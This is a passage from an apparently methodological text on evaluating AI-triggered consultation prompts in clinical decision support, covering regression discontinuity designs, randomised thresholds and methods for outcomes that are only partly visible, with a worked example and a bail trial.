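A hospital that already uses a threshold can study its effect without a trial. A regression discontinuity analysis compares results just below and just above the cutoff. If the upper threshold is 0.65, for example, a case with an output of 0.64 produces a prompt and one with 0.66 does not, even though the two cases are much alike.

Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, illustrate the method with a study of patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung. Doctors were much more likely to order a scan with contrast dye if a blood test result exceeded a cutoff, usually 500 nanograms per millilitre. The average age was about 60 above the cutoff and 50 below it, so simply comparing the two groups' kidney function would have been misleading.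 The age difference was much smaller close to the cutoff. The analysis found no evidence that the scan harmed long-term kidney function.

The design is "sharp" if everyone follows the rule and "fuzzy" if some people don't. Referral is fuzzy because users can ignore a prompt or consult a colleague without one. The analyst can estimate three effects: how much the prompt increases consultations, how much it improves decisions, and how much consulting improves decisions among users who consult because of the prompt. The third is the second divided by the first. For example, if prompts raise the share of cases discussed from 10% to 50% and raise accuracy by 4 percentage points, consulting improves accuracy by an average of 10 points in the additional cases discussed. This holds only if prompts affect accuracy solely by increasing consultations. If the message also makes users more careful, the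 estimated effect of consulting will include the effect of that extra care.

The method assumes that cases just above and below the cutoff would have had similar results without the prompt. Cattaneo and Titiunik recommend checking that patients' characteristics and the number of cases don't jump at the cutoff, and that no effect appears at made-up cutoffs. The comparison can fail if users can influence the score, for instance by re-entering data until the prompt disappears, or if another rule takes effect at the same cutoff. Another problem is that few cases may lie close to the cutoff when a language model states its confidence in round numbers.

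A threshold's effect is harder to test when the same case is scored repeatedly. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) considers hospital alerts that depend on a score measured many times during a stay. An alert can lead to treatment that changes later scores, so if patients are classified by their highest score, those on either side of the cutoff may differ because of the alert itself. Classifying patients by their first score avoids this because no alert can have affected it, but the comparison will be less clear if some patients' scores cross the threshold later.

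The result applies only near the threshold, where a well-designed zone brings the least benefit. In the earlier worked example, a consultation reduces the expected loss from errors by 2.67 at the single cut but by only 0.5 at either threshold, which equals the cost of consulting. A small effect at the threshold is therefore no reason to abandon the zone. The hospital should widen the zone if the saving at the threshold exceeds the cost of consulting, and narrow it if the saving falls short. The two thresholds need separate analyses because one may be in the right place and the other not.

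Such small effects are hard to detect. Palomba and colleagues applied the method to four real datasets and found few significant effects. They attribute this partly to small samples and partly to small differences between the human and the AI near the threshold.

In this comparison, harm from the prompts can also look like a benefit. If users become careless when no prompt appears, their decisions just outside the zone get worse, and the wider gap at the threshold makes the prompts look more useful. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which people change their behaviour because they know about a threshold. For example, a stricter admissions threshold may lead students to study harder, and a comparison at the cutoff misses that effect. Researchers can measure it by randomising the threshold itself. A hospital could randomly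 assign some departments an upper threshold of 0.65 and others 0.75, then compare decisions on all their cases, including those that produce no prompt under either rule.

A hospital with too few peers to consult could use a lottery instead. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a "tie-breaking" design, in which a programme with limited capacity selects at random among people at the eligibility threshold. An early study used it to evaluate mandatory re-employment services for people at risk of long unemployment. A referral system could always prompt in the middle of the zone and prompt at random near its edges. This would be a small randomised trial on the cases where the hospital is least sure a prompt is worthwhile.

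### When only some outcomes are visible

We can use these methods only if we know which decisions were right, but making a decision can prevent us from finding out. If a doctor treats a patient who then recovers, nobody may know whether the patient would have recovered without treatment. Judges face the same problem when they decide on bail, because the court can't observe what a person would have done under a more lenient decision.

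Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that random assignment can still reveal whether assistance improves decisions. They compare decisions with and without AI advice, but the same reasoning works for advice with and without prompts. Suppose two randomly assigned groups of 1,000 patients have these results:

| | Advice alone | Advice with prompts |
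|---|---|---|
| Untreated, and did not need treatment | 660 | 655 |
| Untreated, but needed treatment | 40 | 25 |
| Treated | 300 | 320 |

Prompts reduced the number of misses by 15, which is directly visible. The number of needless treatments is not visible in either group. But random assignment makes the total number of patients who don't need treatment the same in both groups, apart from chance. With prompts, five fewer of these patients went untreated, so five more must have received needless treatment. In general,

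change in false positives = −(change in correct decisions not to treat).

The prompts therefore led to ten more right decisions per 1,000, although nobody knows the accuracy of either group. If a miss is a loss of 10 and a false positive a loss of 5, as in the worked example, the prompts prevented a loss of 125. That would justify up to 250 consultations at 0.5 each.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random selection of cases. The judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. In interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 25% when the judge had. The recommendation had some influence, but it did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. Measuring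 only agreement with the algorithm would have shown the influence but not the lack of a clear benefit.

The method assumes that assistance affects the outcome only through the recorded decision. Referral could easily break this assumption, because a consultation might delay treatment, or the colleague might suggest a better drug while agreeing that the patient needs one. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording whether treatment took place, what type it was and when it happened. The method also assumes that assistance on one case doesn't affect decisions on others, which is doubtful if users get used to prompts. Finally, the method counts treatment as right whenever the patient would have done badly without it, even if the treatment could not have helped.
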